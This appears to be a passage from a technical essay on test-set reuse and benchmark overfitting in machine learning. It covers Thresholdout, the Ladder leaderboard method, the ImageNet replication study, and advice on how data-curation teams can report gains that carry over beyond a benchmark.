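The 63% comes from adding up many weak correlations. An attribute that passes by luck has an average correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels, so 500 of them give a combined signal of about 7.6, against random noise with a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. A signal one third the size of the noise gets 63% of the labels right. A data team does something similar on a smaller scale if it keeps every filtering step that slightly raises the score on the same benchmark.

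Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which reveals as little as possible about the hidden data. Their program, called Thresholdout, works like this:

1. The analyst calculates a score on the visible data and submits the method for checking.
2. The program calculates the score on the holdout set and compares the two. It adds a little random noise to the threshold for this comparison.
3. If the scores differ by less than the threshold, the program returns the visible-data score. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
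4. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout score with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The protection comes from differential privacy, a way of releasing statistics that reveals very little about any single record. In the random-number experiment, Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 percentage points prevented the false result, though its answers could still be wrong by up to about 4 points.

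This imprecision is a serious drawback for data curation. The number of hidden questions needed for m checks, each accurate to within τ, grows at least in proportion to ln(m/β)/τ², where β is the acceptable chance of an error. For 1,000 checks accurate to within 1 point, with a 5% chance of error, that is about 99,000 questions before any constant factors, while VSI-Bench has 5,130. A reusable holdout the size of VSI-Bench could expose a large false gain, but it couldn't confirm a real gain of half a point. The method also needs visible and hidden data of the same kind, which a team could get by splitting a benchmark at random and tuning on one half.

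Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for contest leaderboards:

1. The organiser stores each team's best published score.
2. When the team submits a new entry, the organiser scores it on the hidden data.
3. If the new score beats the stored one by more than a set step, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, the team sees its old score again.

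If the published score rises only in steps of 1 point, a team whose best score is 70 would see no change after an entry that scores 70.8, and would see 71 after one that scores 71.4. The team therefore can't exploit small random changes in its score. On a scale from 0 to 100, the published score could rise only about a hundred times, no matter how many entries the team submitted.

Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically to s/√n, where n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between the new entry and the previous best. If two models differ in correctness on 10% of 1,000 questions, the step is about 1 point.

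The method, called the Ladder, was tested against a simulated attack. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that happen to score at least as well as chance, and combines them by majority vote. On a leaderboard like the one at Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, the combined answers appeared far better than chance, although they did no better than chance on labels the leaderboard didn't use. The Ladder showed only a small false gain. It also worked on 1,785 entries from a real Kaggle contest, producing almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

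*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when one participant has several accounts, the amount of test data the basic Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company would have the same problem if its teams tuned separately on the same hidden test and shared what they learned.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

In theory, years of repeated testing should have made ImageNet an unreliable benchmark. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set in the same way as the original. They collected Flickr photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. They then tested a decade's worth of models on 10,000 new images.

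Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet, an early neural network, went from 56.5% to 44.0%, and one of the best models, PNASNet, went from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking barely changed, and a straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each extra point on the old test came with 1.11 points on the new one. For CIFAR-10, a smaller image-classification benchmark, each extra point came with 1.69 points on new images.

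Recht and colleagues divide the fall in accuracy into three parts. The adaptivity gap comes from fitting models to the particular test images, and the distribution gap comes from differences in how the two test sets were made. The third part is random sampling error, which is only about 1 point with 10,000 images. If researchers had increasingly fitted their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they generally lost slightly less than older ones. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to the distribution gap. They nearly recovered the original accuracies by selecting only the easiest of their new images, which shows how much a score depends on small choices in cleaning the test data.

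The smaller accuracy losses of newer models are less impressive when measured as relative increases in error. PNASNet's error rate rose by 63%, from 17.1% to 27.8%, while AlexNet's rose by 29%. The stable ranking is stronger evidence because it is the same whether one counts correct answers or errors.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion from Kaggle contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Entrants could check their progress repeatedly on a public part of the test data, but the organisers decided the final ranking with a separate part that they used only once. Across more than a hundred contests, Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public part.

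One explanation is that people don't behave like Dwork's simulated analyst. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are effectively following the Ladder. Another is the similarity between models. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania and colleagues (2019) found that ImageNet models agree with one another far more than their accuracies alone would imply, and proved that such similarity reduces overfitting.

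The earlier example of 20 equally good recipes shows why. If the chance errors in their scores from the choice of test questions are independent, the best-scoring recipe looks 1.87 standard deviations better than it is. If those errors have a correlation of 0.75, because the models mostly get the same questions right and wrong, the overestimate falls by half, to 0.93.

### Why targeting differs from reuse

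The ImageNet results are reassuring about reusing the same test images, but less so about choosing training data to suit a test. ImageNet contestants mostly competed by improving models and training methods, whereas data teams can also change the training data to make it more like the test.

A rebuilt test has the same peculiarities as the original. Suppose someone used VSI-Bench's templates to write 5,000 new questions about unfamiliar rooms. A model that had practised on those templates would do about as well on the new questions as on the old ones, even if it had learned only the usual size of a table, so the replication would show no overfitting. Thresholdout and the Ladder would also classify the gain as real, and in a narrow sense it would be, because the model would score higher on any number of new questions of that kind.

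A longer version of Recht and colleagues' breakdown makes the difference clearer:

score on the test − performance in use = (score on the test − expected score on new questions of the same kind) + (expected score on new questions of the same kind − performance in use)

Overusing a test inflates scores on its specific questions. Targeting a benchmark inflates scores on any questions with the same format and source, so a replication, which uses new questions of the same kind, mainly measures the effect of overuse. Measuring the effect of targeting requires questions with a different format or source. For example, when Hsieh and colleagues repaired the altered captions used in testing, only a fifth to a quarter of NegCLIP's gains remained.

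Rankings have also been less stable when the task changes, which reversed the order of UniFilter and the data filtering network, and of BETR and DCLM-Baseline. Neither result contradicts the ImageNet replication, which kept the same task and drew a new sample of questions.

Replications can help a data team detect a dataset that suits the particular photographs in a test. That kind of fit may account for FLYT's last few points of ImageNet accuracy. But good results on a replication don't show that a skill extends beyond the benchmark's kind of question.

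### What to report

To measure how much of its gain carries over, a team should choose its held-out tests before trying any recipe. It should not use their scores in any later decision, including setting filters and choosing the final version. If a team compares five equally good pipelines on the held-out suite and publishes the best, the published score will partly reflect luck, which the suite was meant to exclude.

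The held-out suite should include at least one test of each ability the team targets, preferably with different images and a different answer format. Without these tests, carry-over may drop only because the held-out suite covers other skills. Tests that are too similar to the tuning benchmarks inflate carry-over. Tuning on RefCOCO and holding out RefCOCO+, for example, would make it look excellent, because both test whether a model can draw boxes around objects in COCO photographs. Giving every model the same brief practice before the test can show how much of a gain came from familiarity with the format.

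Several training seeds guard against lucky runs but not against a lucky choice of questions. For two recipes, the standard error of the difference in their scores is roughly

√(2σ²/k + p/q)

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds, k is the number of seeds per recipe, p is the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right, and q is the number of questions. Suppose σ is 0.3 points, p is 10%, and the team uses three seeds and 1,000 questions. The standard error is about 1.03 points. Ten seeds would lower it only to 1.01, while ten times as many questions would lower it to 0.4. The formula is approximate, because some of the disagreement between models comes from their seeds. But for a small benchmark, adding questions usually reduces the error more than adding seeds, and it doesn't require extra training.

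Teams should also publish every test result alongside any average, since one large test can account for the whole gain, as in DCVLR. Publishing the model's answers to individual questions would be even better, because outsiders could then calculate p and check which kinds of question the model improved on.

Human judgements can reveal problems that all of these benchmarks miss. In 2024, the developers of the open vision-language model Molmo compared models' average scores on 11 academic benchmarks with people's choices between pairs of answers. The two rankings largely agreed, with the main exception of Qwen2-VL, which did very well on the benchmarks but less well in the human comparisons. The study couldn't show whether Qwen2-VL's training data caused this gap, because the models differed in many other ways. A data team can isolate the effect of training data by asking people to compare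 answers from two models that differ only in the data they were trained on.

Small preferences take many judgements to detect. If people prefer the new model's answers 54% of the time, a team needs about 600 independent judgements to reduce the margin of error to 4 points. If they prefer them 52% of the time, it needs about 2,400 to reduce the margin to 2 points. People may also favour an answer because it is longer or sounds confident, and they can miss a wrong number in a dense chart. For charts, documents and counting, having people check each answer against the image is safer than asking which answer they prefer.
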